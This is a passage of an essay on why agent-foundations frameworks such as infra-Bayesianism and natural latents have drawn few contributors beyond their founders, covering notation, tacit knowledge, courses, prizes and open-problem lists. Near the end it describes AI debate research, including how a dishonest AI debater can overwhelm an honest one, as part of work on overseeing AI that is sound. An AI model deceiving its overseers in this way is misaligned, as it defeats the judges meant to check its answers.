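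Now someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. If the person updates every possible distribution separately, the lower limit on the probability becomes 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so the person switches to black and abandons the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff wrote that every existing update rule for such preferences, including the one from 1993, led to this kind of reversal somewhere in their example. They presented their own rules as the first to avoid such reversals in general while keeping the caution that makes people prefer known odds.

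A drawback of their rules is that what a person should do after an event can depend on the options available earlier and on what the person chose. Pires had defended the opposite principle, that once an event has happened, only what can still happen should matter. If every distribution gives the event a positive probability, this principle and a few others imply that one should update every distribution separately, the method that produced the tie. Pires considered it the right method for cautious people, who would discard a distribution only if they were sure it could not be the true one.

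Kosoy and Appel side with Hanany and Klibanoff on this question, but their post treats dynamic consistency as an obvious requirement. One reader objected in the comments, asking why the earlier self, who hadn't seen the coin, should be right and the later self, who is indifferent between the two answers, should be wrong. The reader had independently arrived at Pires's position. Someone who knew the economics could have pointed to two decades of argument on both sides.

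The new vocabulary also hides infra-Bayesianism from the people best prepared to extend it. Imprecise probability is a field of its own, with textbooks, a society and a summer school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* treats a set of probability functions as the more general way to represent imprecise belief. At the society's 2026 school in Munich, Quaeghebeur's *Imprecise probability foundations* (2026) spent 50 minutes of a full day of introductory teaching on credal sets. Students who attended already know the objects from which infra-Bayesianism starts, but they would not find the theory by searching for the terms they had learned. The vocabulary also makes it harder to connect outside results to infra-Bayesianism. The founder who named the 1993 paper added that a 2020 result by Tian and colleagues, stated for zero-sum games, can also be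 read as a learning guarantee for an infra-Bayesian agent.

New names can be useful. A reader who knows what a Markov kernel is can guess roughly what an infrakernel does, and the shared prefix shows which definitions are related. Kosoy's later papers nevertheless use "imprecise" and "robust", which learning theorists already understand.

### Frameworks that are easier to read

If heavy mathematics were the main obstacle, frameworks that need less of it should have more contributors. Finite factored sets need very little mathematics to get started, and a reader who has followed the example of the numbers 0 to 3 has understood the central definition. Natural latents need only the idea that two quantities can be independent once a third is known, which is taught in a first course on probability. The basic object in Cartesian frames is a table, although the maps between tables take some practice.

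Yet the central paper on natural latents has only the framework's two founders as authors, and most of the new co-authors on factored sets joined through MIRI. Several outsiders wrote about factored sets within two years. Infra-Bayesianism drew fewer relative to the attention it received, so lighter notation may have helped a little. But none of these frameworks has a community that would clearly continue without its founders.

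The comparison has only four cases, and they differ in much besides notation. An easy definition can also lead quickly to hard mathematics. Garrabrant's theory of factored sets is simple because it deals with finite sets, and Mayer needed measure theory to extend its main theorem to continuous quantities. Factored sets are easier to start learning than infra-Bayesianism, but the difference is smaller for someone who wants to prove a new theorem.

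### Knowledge that founders have not written down

Clearer notation would not help with ideas that nobody has written down. In a later review of the founding post, one of its authors wrote that many of the posts that followed would now be better replaced by a fresh explanation. The review's example was the Nirvana trick, which is used in problems where someone predicts the agent's choice. The agent imagines that it would get infinite reward if the prediction were wrong, so its worst case never includes a wrong prediction. In 2020 the trick had seemed a "weird hack that happens to work", but it had since turned out to follow naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics. A person can learn that explanation by talking to the author but not by reading the original post.

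Other parts of the theory came up only in conversation. When a reader asked in a comment why an agent should assume the worst, a founder replied with an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might want from an agent can be restated as a worst-case problem of the infra-Bayesian kind. This is a strong reason to accept one of the theory's most disputed assumptions. In the discussion of Demski's post, a founder also mentioned new regret bounds for a type of bandit problem. Kosoy's paper on such bandits came out in 2024, so anyone who relied on published work was well behind the people in that conversation.

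Several readers say they understood the theory only after hearing someone talk about it. Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research in a newsletter, said the AXRP interview with Kosoy finally let him understand the founding sequence well enough to describe it. A reader of Demski's post said the same interview was probably the first thing on the subject they had not given up on. Kosoy and Appel seem to have expected readers to struggle. They warned that nobody could read the sequence in one sitting and offered to answer questions in a group reading on a chat server.

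Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on in person and that is missing from the written record. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied it in British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. Success was easy to recognise, because a laser either works or doesn't. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and anyone could read about it. Collins interviewed the scientists and traced who had learned from whom.

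He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, or with help only from people who had not built one. Some laboratories failed even after long contact with people who had. Rivalry explains part of this, since some scientists answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. But the builders also did not always know which details mattered. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and people who copied the layout of a working machine could get this right without knowing it was important.

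Collins later described a longer delay. Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, and Western groups could not repeat the result for about twenty years, until a Glasgow group worked side by side with the Russians.

A reader can check a proof without meeting its author, so Collins's finding about lasers applies less to verifying results in agent foundations than to producing them. Someone who wants to extend infra-Bayesianism needs to know things that papers seldom record, such as which definitions the founders have dropped, which conjectures they have already tried to prove, and which version of an infradistribution suits a given problem.

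The historian David Kaiser studied a closer parallel, a theoretical tool called Feynman diagrams. These line drawings help physicists organise long calculations about particles. When Richard Feynman presented them to leading physicists in 1948, most of his listeners could not follow him. Freeman Dyson, who had learned the method by talking with Feynman, published an account in 1949 that explained how to derive and use the rules. In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), Kaiser uses articles, letters, lecture notes and dissertations to trace what happened next.

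Dyson's articles on Feynman diagrams were widely available, but the diagrams spread mostly through personal contact. Young physicists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton learned them from Dyson and from one another, then took posts elsewhere and taught their own students. Early use clustered in departments that had someone who had learned them this way. Physicists in different places also came to draw the diagrams differently and use them for different calculations, which is consistent with learning from local teachers. Soviet physicists could read the articles but took up the diagrams more slowly, because the Cold War had cut off almost all visits to and from colleagues abroad who used them. Japanese physicists, who already had closely related methods, took them up more quickly.

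In *The Power of a Good Idea* (2006), Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias, Kaiser and Castillo-Chávez fitted epidemic models to counts of the physicists who had begun using Feynman diagrams in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. The models treated a physicist who adopted the diagrams like a person who catches an infection and can pass it on. Some versions added an incubation period, during which a physicist has met the idea but does not use it yet, and a group of sceptics who never adopt it. The main differences from an ordinary disease were that physicists deliberately brought people together and that those who adopted the idea kept it for a long time.

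The fit is weak evidence that personal contact caused the spread, since many processes produce a similar curve. The historical evidence comes from Kaiser's own research. The model is more useful for showing why it matters how long contributors stay. Suppose each contributor to a framework trains one new contributor every five years. If contributors remain active for ten years, each trains two successors and the community grows. If they leave after one year, each trains 0.2 on average and the community dies out. Apart from the founders, few authors on LessWrong's infra-Bayesianism index have returned to post in a second year.

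Feynman diagrams also greatly shortened calculations that physicists already needed to do, so physicists had an immediate reason to listen to a visitor who knew the method. No framework in agent foundations has this advantage yet. Matolcsi left for other work despite having had the long personal contact that Collins thought necessary.

The Princeton physicists became important to the method when they taught it to people who had never met Dyson or Feynman. The one clear case of this in infra-Bayesianism so far is the group that Paul Rapoport mentored for the 2026 paper on reinforcement learning.

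## Textbooks, courses and rewritten introductions

If founders pass on much of what they know only in conversation, better teaching material ought to help. Readers of infra-Bayesianism have often asked for a textbook. Since 2020 its founders and followers have tried almost everything else, including exercises, videos, a prize contest and an online course. LessWrong's index lists 24 posts that explain or comment on the theory and at most 23 that contain new results. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore a fair test of the claim that frameworks stay with their founders because nobody has explained them well.

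### Group readings, a podcast and a job offer

Kosoy and Appel began teaching their theory as soon as they published it. In the founding post they announced a group reading, which was also meant to "hopefully get collaborators". But until the spring of 2022, the two of them wrote every post on LessWrong's index that developed the theory.

Other people meanwhile tried to explain infra-Bayesianism. Adam Shimi posted a long summary in January 2021, and Daniel Filan's first interview with Kosoy followed in March. The interview reached several readers who had given up on the posts, perhaps because Filan kept stopping her to ask for definitions. Kosoy told him that listeners could get the basic intuition by thinking of plain sets of probabilities. With only two possible outcomes, this means replacing a single probability with an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.45. *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy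 Watch/Discuss Party* was an event based on the recording, with half an hour for listening and an hour and a half for discussion.

Kosoy's own support at the time came from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. The same fund paid for the second interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), which came 19 months after the founding posts. Filan asked her what other people's work fitted well with her theory, and she knew of none that obviously did. The closest she could name was a post by Abram Demski, which she had read a couple of days earlier, about how an AI and a human with different points of view could share a notion of truth.

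Appel planned a "living textbook" that he would revise as the theory changed. When someone asked for a version to use in a curriculum, he recommended his exercises instead. Writing as Diffractor, he called them the textbook's exercise section and said that people learn more from proving things than from "slogging through the old posts". But he did not know how hard other people would find them, because few had worked through the whole set.

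In March 2022, Demski advertised a job for someone to explain the theory afresh from the ground up, help with the textbook and exercises, and edit further posts. The person had to understand all the mathematics and also be a good editor. Some readers doubted that one person should do all this. One proposed a wiki, because a single writer would have to master the whole theory before publishing anything, while many people could improve a shared page a little at a time. Another wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave up some generality. When someone later asked whether the offer had led to a hire who produced something, the reply was "Yes", but it didn't name the person.

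### Exercises and videos

Appel published the first exercise sheet that September. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added proof sketches, definitions and commentary to his problems in *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022), a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Viktoria Malyasova and others tested the sheet.

The problems lead readers to a result called the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures, and the early ones need little more than graph paper. Suppose an agent puts a value on every bet it might face, and its values meet four conditions. Better payoffs never lower a bet's value. A bet that pays nothing is worth at least 0. Changing each payoff by at most some amount changes the bet's value by at most that amount. A hedge that blends two bets is worth at least as much as the same blend of their separate values.

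In the simplest case, a bet is a single payoff x, and the agent's values form a curve. For example, the value could be x when x is below 0.5, and 0.5x + 0.25 when it is above. This curve meets all four conditions, and at every point it is the lower of two straight lines, x and 0.5x + 0.25. Each line's slope and starting height are the measure and the extra number from the coin game, here (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.25). With several possible outcomes, the slope becomes a list of weights, one for each outcome.

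The reader then proves that any agent whose values meet the four conditions takes the lowest value over some set of such pairs, and that any such set produces values that meet the conditions. The worst-case rule, which many readers of the 2020 posts found arbitrary, therefore follows from never being averse to a hedge. One reader who typed out solutions to most of the problems ended with "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat." A sceptic may still reject the hedging condition, but knows which assumption to dispute.

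Another reader posted a complete set of solutions on a blog, so at least two people outside the project did what Appel had hoped for. He had also announced more sheets and said he would publish them unpolished if necessary. By May 2026, LessWrong's index listed neither a second sheet nor a textbook.

Parker and Garrod also made a series of videos for beginners during a summer fellowship at SERI, with Appel as their mentor. They estimated that together they spent about 400 hours learning the theory and about 320 more writing, filming and editing. The first four videos cover background so that viewers don't have to look things up. A later video describes a proposal by Kosoy for building a safe AI, and Parker and Garrod warned that parts of it would probably be out of date by the time people watched it.

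### A prize for an explanation in game theory

In March 2023 John Wentworth, the co-founder of natural latents, offered $500 for an accessible account of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory (*$500 Bounty/Contest*, Wentworth 2023). The translation is natural because planning for the worst case over a set is like playing against an opponent who picks the member of the set that is worst for you. Kosoy had told him in person that this reading basically worked and that she had a result about it somewhere. He entered his own three-paragraph best guess as a baseline and would pay nobody if no entry improved on it. He admitted that $500 probably didn't cover the effort, and other people added $980.

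According to *Result Of The Bounty/Contest To Explain Infra-Bayes* (2023), no entry did quite what the contest's organizer had asked. He paid 75% of the pool, or $1,110, to David Matolcsi for a short explanation without mathematics. He thought it was the best conceptual account so far, and the only introduction he had seen that really departed from the founders' way of explaining the theory.

Matolcsi had already studied the theory with Kosoy, so the money paid for a write-up but did not bring in a new student. He posted the winning explanation just over an hour after his criticism of the monotonicity principle. A user called Lorxus had a longer, more mathematical rewrite ready in August, three months after Wentworth had paid the prize.

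### Lectures and a new introduction

From 2024 the teaching came mainly from Kosoy and people who worked with her. After she shared her video lectures that October, her colleague Gergely Szucs, who posts as Yegreg, offered a live course. In *Announcement: Learning Theory Online Course*, Gergely and Kōshin (2025) invited anyone with the mathematical skill of a university maths student, whether or not they had a degree. Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford, lectured on behalf of ALTER, a research non-profit. Kōshin, from the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist training centre in Vermont, handled the logistics.

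The course ran for six weeks at four hours a week and covered only the beginning of a path from classical learning theory to infra-Bayesianism. In October 2025, Kosoy released the recordings in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers* and told viewers who felt ready for research to apply to her own track in the PIBBSS fellowship. A commenter who spoke for the course said they had no plans to run it again.

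Brittany Gelb's introduction appeared in the same year. MIRI commissioned it, and she continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's group. She opens with a bet in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks Bob one of them. Bob gains $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't, and he may decline the bet. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes his answer doesn't affect the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents on average and accepts.

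But Omega can foresee Bob's answers, and always asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob has a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, so he loses 3/4 of the time, for an average loss of 47.5 cents a round. An infra-Bayesian called Ingrid leaves open how Omega chooses the question. Her hypotheses include an Omega that always picks the question she would get wrong. Betting loses money in that worst case, so she refuses to bet.

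The example takes a few lines of arithmetic and shows what the theory is for before any of its terms are defined. The later parts are also in an order that is easier to follow than that of the 2020 posts. Gelb reviews ordinary reinforcement learning, then works with plain sets of distributions. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces the more general objects only in its fifth and last part, where they are needed for decision problems with predictors.

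Her five main posts are about as long as the three main posts that opened the 2020 sequence, at 79 and 82 minutes by LessWrong's estimates of reading time. Her proofs take 24 minutes to read, down from 153, but she proves fewer and simpler theorems, and a reader who wants the general theory still has to go back to the old proofs.

The comments changed too. Many readers of earlier posts had never got as far as arguing about the substance of the theory, but under her opening post a reader questioned her claim that an agent can't learn about a world more complex than itself. The reader imagined a machine that receives networks and computes either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections. A learner must find out which. Both quantities are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can submit a network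 of n points in which every point is connected to every other, and the answer will be n in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no hypothesis class people could write down and learn from would contain an exact description of the real universe.

### Who pays for explanation

Wentworth had asked for more of this work in *Call For Distillers*, which he posted twelve days after Demski's job offer. On the alignment forums, "distillation" means writing that explains existing results more clearly. Parker and Garrod's figures show why it can be worth paying for. They each needed about 200 hours to learn the theory. If their videos saved each serious learner a quarter of that time, seven learners would together save more than the 320 hours the videos took to make.

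Few people make a living from explaining these frameworks. Explaining infra-Bayesianism well takes almost the same knowledge as doing research in it, and Szucs had published his own research before he taught the course. The funding has also been small or temporary, such as a summer fellowship, a prize or a commission. Wentworth's whole prize pool, divided by the 720 hours that Parker and Garrod put in, would have come to about $2 an hour.

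Commenters on Demski's offer saw the difficulty a year before the contest. One said they would not take on a long project for the chance of a prize, especially if the result depended on somebody's subjective judgement. They suggested offering bounties for work that takes a couple of weeks, then hiring the people who did it well. Another suggestion was to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for a few hundred hours of work.

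Someone who explains a young theory must also keep up with the changes its founders make, whereas the writer of a calculus textbook can expect it to last for decades. Appel wanted his textbook to be a living one because of such changes, and Parker and Garrod attached a warning about them to their video.

### Readers who became contributors

New contributors appeared after the teaching material improved. From December 2022 on, several people other than the founders posted work on infra-Bayesian ideas to LessWrong. The reinforcement learning paper by Aryal and colleagues came out a year after Gelb's first post.

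These authors, however, often had personal connections as well as the teaching material. Matolcsi, who wrote about the theory's performance guarantees in February 2023, had been Kosoy's mentee. Szucs had been working with Kosoy for about a year when he wrote on quantum mechanics. Marcus Ogren, who proposed the non-monotonic version of physicalism, is Kosoy's spouse. Hannah Gabor, who apparently wrote the post on haggling, commented on Gelb's drafts, as Kosoy did. Aryal and colleagues had a mentor. Pablo Villalobos, who compared infradistributions with causal abstractions in December 2022, had no obvious connection of this kind.

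Most of the people who wrote explainers moved on. Besides Shimi and Larsen, several people rewrote the introduction in 2022 and 2023. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, for instance, works through the update rule on a concrete example and finds that it can make an agent extremely sensitive to outliers. Except possibly for Lorxus, who entered a piece for a prize from ALTER, none of these volunteers later posted work developing the theory on the index under their own name. Malyasova, who had tested the exercises, came closest to going from learner to author. Six months later she posted about fixed points in a kind of population game, though her title doesn't mention infra-Bayesianism.

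Magdalena Wache is a clearer success for finite factored sets. She explained the theory in pictures before she became Garrabrant's co-author. But she was affiliated with MIRI by then, so her explanation may have been a sign that she was already becoming involved. Natural latents have needed an interpreter less, because their definition is easy to follow.

Language models might eventually make learning easier, but the models helped Kosoy and Pathak, who already knew the theory, and teaching the framework to a newcomer is a different task.

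It is unknown how many people would have contributed since 2020 without the exercises, videos and introductions. There might have been no outside contributors. The best introduction is also recent, and a reader who started with it in 2025 has had little time to prove anything new. Still, the evidence counts against the claim that the theory lacked only a good introduction. Wentworth said Matolcsi's explanation gave him a decent intuitive idea of what the theory does, but he kept working on natural latents.

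In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), Kosoy proposed a scheme in which participants would choose a project from a list she provided. Vinayak Pathak, her newest co-author, asked in the comments whether he could see the list before he spent time on an application. In 2022, a reader of the exercise sheet had asked whether a list of open and tractable problems was available anywhere.

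## Open problems and agreement on what counts as progress

To contribute to a theory, a newcomer must understand it and also have a question that the published work leaves open, that they can attempt with the tools they have, and whose answer other people can check. Doctoral students get such questions from a supervisor. If only the founder of a framework can pose these questions, or can tell whether an answer is right and worth having, the framework can take on only as many newcomers as the founder has time to supervise.

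### Proving a bound and choosing a definition

Suppose a founder asks for a proof that, in some bandit problem, a learner can keep its regret from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds. A student who has never met the founder can look up the definitions, try the standard techniques of learning theory and post an attempt. Anyone with the same training can check it for mistakes. A weaker bound counts as partial progress, and a proof that no learner can achieve the original bound also settles the problem.

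Now suppose the founder asks the student for the right definition of an agent. The student proposes that an agent is anything whose behaviour is easiest to predict by assuming it has a goal. A thermostat might then qualify, because assuming it wants the room to be at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour rather well. Some people will call this a flaw and others will accept it. No proof can settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on what the definition is for. The student may spend months on a consistent definition and still need the founder to judge whether it is useful.

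In the post *Agent foundations*, researcher Alex Altair describes how the field of that name sits awkwardly between science and mathematics. Scientists look for theories that explain what they observe, while mathematicians derive theorems that need not describe anything real. Altair studies agents, which exist in the real world, by almost purely mathematical methods, and he is not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones to use.

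Definitions sometimes win general agreement. In a published conversation, Alex Altair and Elizabeth, a collaborator interested in the history of chaos theory, discussed how this happened with computation. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians shared an informal idea of a calculation that a person could carry out, and several proposed formal versions of it. Alan Turing's version, the Turing machine, persuaded the others because it modelled a person following instructions. Within a few years, mathematicians had proved the rival definitions were either equivalent to his or narrower. Altair expects that if agent foundations gets a paradigm, it will come the same way, from a framework that readers recognise as right. When Elizabeth asked whether the field was reducing anyone's confusion yet, he said it was not.

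The equivalence proofs are the part of this history that outsiders could have done. Anyone could check whether two formal definitions picked out the same calculations, even though nobody could prove that Turing's definition captured the informal idea of calculation. Agent foundations could use more problems of this type. One example is the comparison of infradistributions with causal abstractions by Pablo Villalobos, who had no obvious tie to the founders.

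### Whether theory needs experiments

Altair wrote that people sometimes ask researchers in his field what experiments they plan to run, and that the question feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. The powerful agents he studies don't exist, and creating one to experiment on would be too dangerous. He also thinks experiments would not help, because researchers already have the information they need about agents but have not yet understood it, much as the axioms already settle whether a mathematical conjecture is true.

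A reader who does not work on AI safety argued in a comment on the post that most elegant mathematics never describes anything outside itself, and that people remember the exceptions because they are so striking. The reader also pointed out that Altair could test a theory of agency on humans and today's AI models. If the theory applies to neither, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first dangerous AI, which may be just as messy. The reader thought one of the most important questions was the empirical one of how far real systems behave like agents at all. Computation may also have been unusually easy to define, and nobody has managed to define many other ideas that seem just as clear.

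Another reader answered by listing concepts that came largely from thinking, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Turing machines, and added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that such ideas lasted because scientists later tested and corrected them.

Altair has a strong case that definitions need not come from experiments, since Turing did not need a laboratory for his. Experiments would also help with recruitment, though, which neither side discussed. An experiment's outcome does not depend on the founder's opinion, so a stranger can run one and know they have learned something. Aryal and colleagues, for example, could measure how often their infra-Bayesian agent met with catastrophe without asking Kosoy whether the result was interesting. But their experiment tested only whether the theory's decision rule works as intended in a small problem, whereas the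 critic wanted evidence that the theory describes real agents.

### Explaining a frame or solving a shared problem

Researchers in agent foundations have received opposite advice on how to win agreement. Wentworth wrote that because the field has no shared way of framing its problems, researchers have to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, tools and strategy, and that this discussion is a necessary step towards a paradigm.

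Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thought this misread Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm gains status by solving a few problems that people in the field already regard as urgent. Kwa concluded that researchers should find out which problems other camps consider important and solve them with their own methods. As a test, he suggested trying to impress five people with widely differing approaches, including Nate Soares of MIRI and David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. A result that impressed all five would do more to establish a framework than further explanation would.

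The history of infra-Bayesianism supports Kwa's view. Its founders and their helpers have explained it for six years and gained few contributors, whereas Feynman diagrams helped with a problem physicists already had. But Kwa's advice is hard to follow in agent foundations because the camps share so few problems. Kosoy's bandit theorems have impressed referees in learning theory, a field outside the five camps. Kwa also granted that a researcher must develop a frame before it can solve anyone's problem, and most of the founders would probably say they are still at that stage.

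One researcher, who publishes mainly in papers, made a related complaint about the forum. The researcher wrote that a newcomer to work in MIRI's style can either show what is wrong with someone else's paradigm or propose a useful new one, and that the first gets far more attention there. Engineers and scientists usually try hard to build on one another's work, but this researcher compared the forum's discussions to crabs in a bucket, which pull down any crab that tries to climb out.

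The complaint may be fair about the forum in general, but it fits infra-Bayesianism poorly. Only three of the 69 posts on LessWrong's index are criticism, and most forum users have neither criticized the theory nor built on it. The complaint's two options also leave out extending someone else's framework, and founder-dependent theories lack people who do that.

### The ALTER prize

In September 2022 Kosoy tried to attract such extensions by announcing, on behalf of ALTER, a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda. Entrants had until October 2023. She hoped to hire the winner, and offered no mentoring because she wanted to find people who could work with little guidance. The prize was therefore a direct test of whether people could extend the theory on their own, though she offered to comment on well-written proposals, and she and Appel often answered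 technical questions on a chat server.

The prize received one submission, presumably the piece by Lorxus, and the judges did not think it was good enough. Kosoy had planned to choose three finalists, and each judge on a panel would score them from 0 to 4. A submission needed at least 12 points out of 16 to win.

Several features of the contest may have put people off. Kosoy listed eight topics, but most were areas of study, such as "infra-Bayesian logic in general", or open-ended questions, such as how much the theory helps learners whose hypotheses leave out the other learners they face. Entrants had to find a specific theorem to prove and guess whether it was true and whether the judges would care. An entry had to contain either a relevant new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected definition with many natural properties. Kosoy's four examples of results that would have met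 this standard when they were new were all by her or Appel, so newcomers were competing with the founders' best work. One reader commented, "Sadly, I'm far from good enough to make any sort of meaningful contributions here."

The contest also ended before Kosoy's lectures and Gelb's introduction existed, so few people had the necessary training. The same prize might do better today.

Prizes can affect founders as well. Kosoy said that without an earlier alignment prize, she would probably have written her first long statement of the agenda much later or not at all, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. That high standard discourages founders from writing documents that tell other people what remains to be done.

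### Two bounties on natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell offered far less money for much narrower questions. In April 2025 they offered a $500 prize on a conjecture about natural latents, which can be stochastic or deterministic. Suppose that below a certain temperature a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples. Temperature is then a natural latent over these two signs, because either one tells you nearly as much about it as both together. It is stochastic because neither sign fixes the exact temperature. Whether it is cold enough for the signs to appear is a deterministic natural latent, because either sign settles it. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with an error at most a constant multiple as large. If this is true, theorems about how two agents' concepts correspond become simpler and need fewer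 assumptions.

Two fair coins that agree 89% of the time illustrate what the constant measures. The coins share 0.5 bits of information, and a latent that never changes leaves all of it unexplained. A latent that copies the first coin explains the link, but knowing the second coin still leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the latent. A third, noisy latent takes the coins' shared value 95% of the time when they agree and a random value when they disagree. Its total error is about 0.275 bits, so the error of either deterministic latent is about 1.82 times as large.

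Nobody claimed the bounty for four months. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. ("∃" means "there exists".) They said they had spent most of those four months on the problem.

Two outsiders, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, had been about to try for the prize money. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they explain that they instead worked through the published proof, hoping to improve its constant. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in it. A step that was supposed to increase the error only slightly could increase it without limit. Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples.

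They then spent months on the conjecture itself. They nearly proved it for two fair coins, and the worst ratio they could find anywhere was about 1.82. They thought an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. Language models had written it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it established a constant of 1771. For two coins, this bound is only informative when the stochastic latent's error is below about 0.0003 bits, because either a latent that never varies or a copy of one coin always has an error of at most 0.5 bits. But the proof showed that one finite constant works for every pair of variables, however many values they take.

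Readers improved on it in the comments, and nobody needed to ask the founders whether the results were correct. Using AI models, they lowered the constant to 698 and later to 96, and one of them proved a version for any number of variables. The same reader showed that the constant for two variables can't be lower than about 1.948. One reader had written out the conjecture in Lean, without AI, before Lorell's announcement, and connected the new proof to that version to avoid trusting any AI's account of what it had proved.

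In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered their other bounty, $500 for a proof that any two variables have a maximal "redund". A redund is a quantity about which either variable alone gives nearly as much information as both together, and a maximal redund contains all the information in every other redund. Its error could again be at most a constant multiple of the error allowed for the others. The bounty drew an outside attempt at refutation. One reader observed that a maximal redund generalises Gács–Körner common information, a quantity from information theory, and doubted that the problem was tractable.

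Another reader later posted a counterexample that uses a string of 1,000 random bits and a copy that goes completely blank one time in a thousand. Each bit is a redund with a tiny error, because the copy almost always reveals it. The maximal redund therefore has to contain all 1,000 bits. It can't reliably go blank whenever the copy does, because someone holding only the original string can't tell when that happens. So in some fixed share of the blank cases it still contains the whole string, and someone holding only the copy is missing 1,000 bits. The average error is then around 1 bit, compared with the 0.001 allowed for each redund, and the gap grows without limit as the string gets longer.

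With a hundredth of the money, Wentworth and Lorell's conjectures attracted far more work than ALTER's prize. The conjectures fit on a page and need only basic information theory, and people could test them numerically before trying to prove anything. The comparison is imperfect, though, because much of the work on the first conjecture came in 2026, when AI models could do a large part of the proving, and some readers joined in to use up their weekly allowance of computing. One of the most active participants said that the problem had been a fun challenge but was not especially important for the wider work on abstractions. The founders still choose which conjectures matter, and it is unclear how many of these solvers would pose one of their own.

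### Lists written for strangers

Researchers in some parts of alignment publish long lists of open problems. The usual example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks do what they do. In late 2022 Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in that field, published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which grades the problems by difficulty and gives advice on how to begin. A beginner can take a small language model, guess which of its parts perform some task, switch them off and see whether the model can still do the task. Researchers in the field still argue over basic terms, such as what counts as a "feature" of a network. Newcomers can therefore start work in a field before its researchers agree on definitions, if they can run experiments.

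Theorists can't copy this method directly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has tried an approach better suited to frameworks. Its alignment team takes a proposal for making AI safe, writes out the argument that it would work, and looks for gaps. It then tries to restate each gap as a problem in an established field, such as complexity theory, and funds specialists in that field who don't yet work on alignment. In its 2025 agenda, UK AISI said most of these problems are independent of one another and that people can understand them without knowing the whole argument. It thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

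Most of its examples concern debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, now at UK AISI, proposed debate with colleagues in 2018. A known weakness is that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, one system splits a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten subproblems on improving debate. A complexity theorist could start immediately on one of them, which concerns a proof's reliance on an algorithm that takes exponential time: "We think this is likely necessary; prove the claim, or find a counterexample."

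Even definitions are easier to search for when it is clear what they are needed for. UK AISI asks for a formal definition of honesty and suggests one, roughly that no simple test can do much better than chance at telling a system's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The definition is meant to let a guarantee for debate hold under weaker assumptions than it needs now. An outsider can check whether a proposed definition achieves this, but there is no such test for "the right definition of an agent". UK AISI admitted in the agenda that many of its problems were not yet concrete enough to work on.

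According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and made 60 grants from a fund of £27 million. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, had described a core aim as getting more experts in theory to work on safety, including people new to the subject. One grant went to Dirk Bergemann, an economist at Yale, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites a paper that he and his colleagues have since written on giving AI systems reasons to be honest. But the grants were worth up to £1 million each, and the money probably attracted many people whom the list of problems alone would not have. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, so it will become clearer how many people keep working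 on these problems without it.

Two 2026 papers on debate change or even replace a founder's design, which has seldom happened to the four frameworks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* studies stability, the condition that makes prover-estimator debate work. Stability roughly means that the final answer must not depend on small errors in the estimates. UK AISI had asked whether this was the right condition. The paper treats it as equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already study, so they can apply their existing results to it. *How to Avoid Debate* removes the second debater and has a single system commit to its intermediate answers at the start, using a checksum, so that it can't change them later. The two papers may not have been prompted by UK AISI's list, since theorists had worked on debate for years.

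The same list has an entry for entirely new paradigms, where UK AISI gives a short reading list but no subproblems. The readings include Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper on regret bounds. A complexity theorist who reads it will find an infra-Bayesian theorem, but no statement of what UK AISI would like someone to prove next.

### A founder who solved too much

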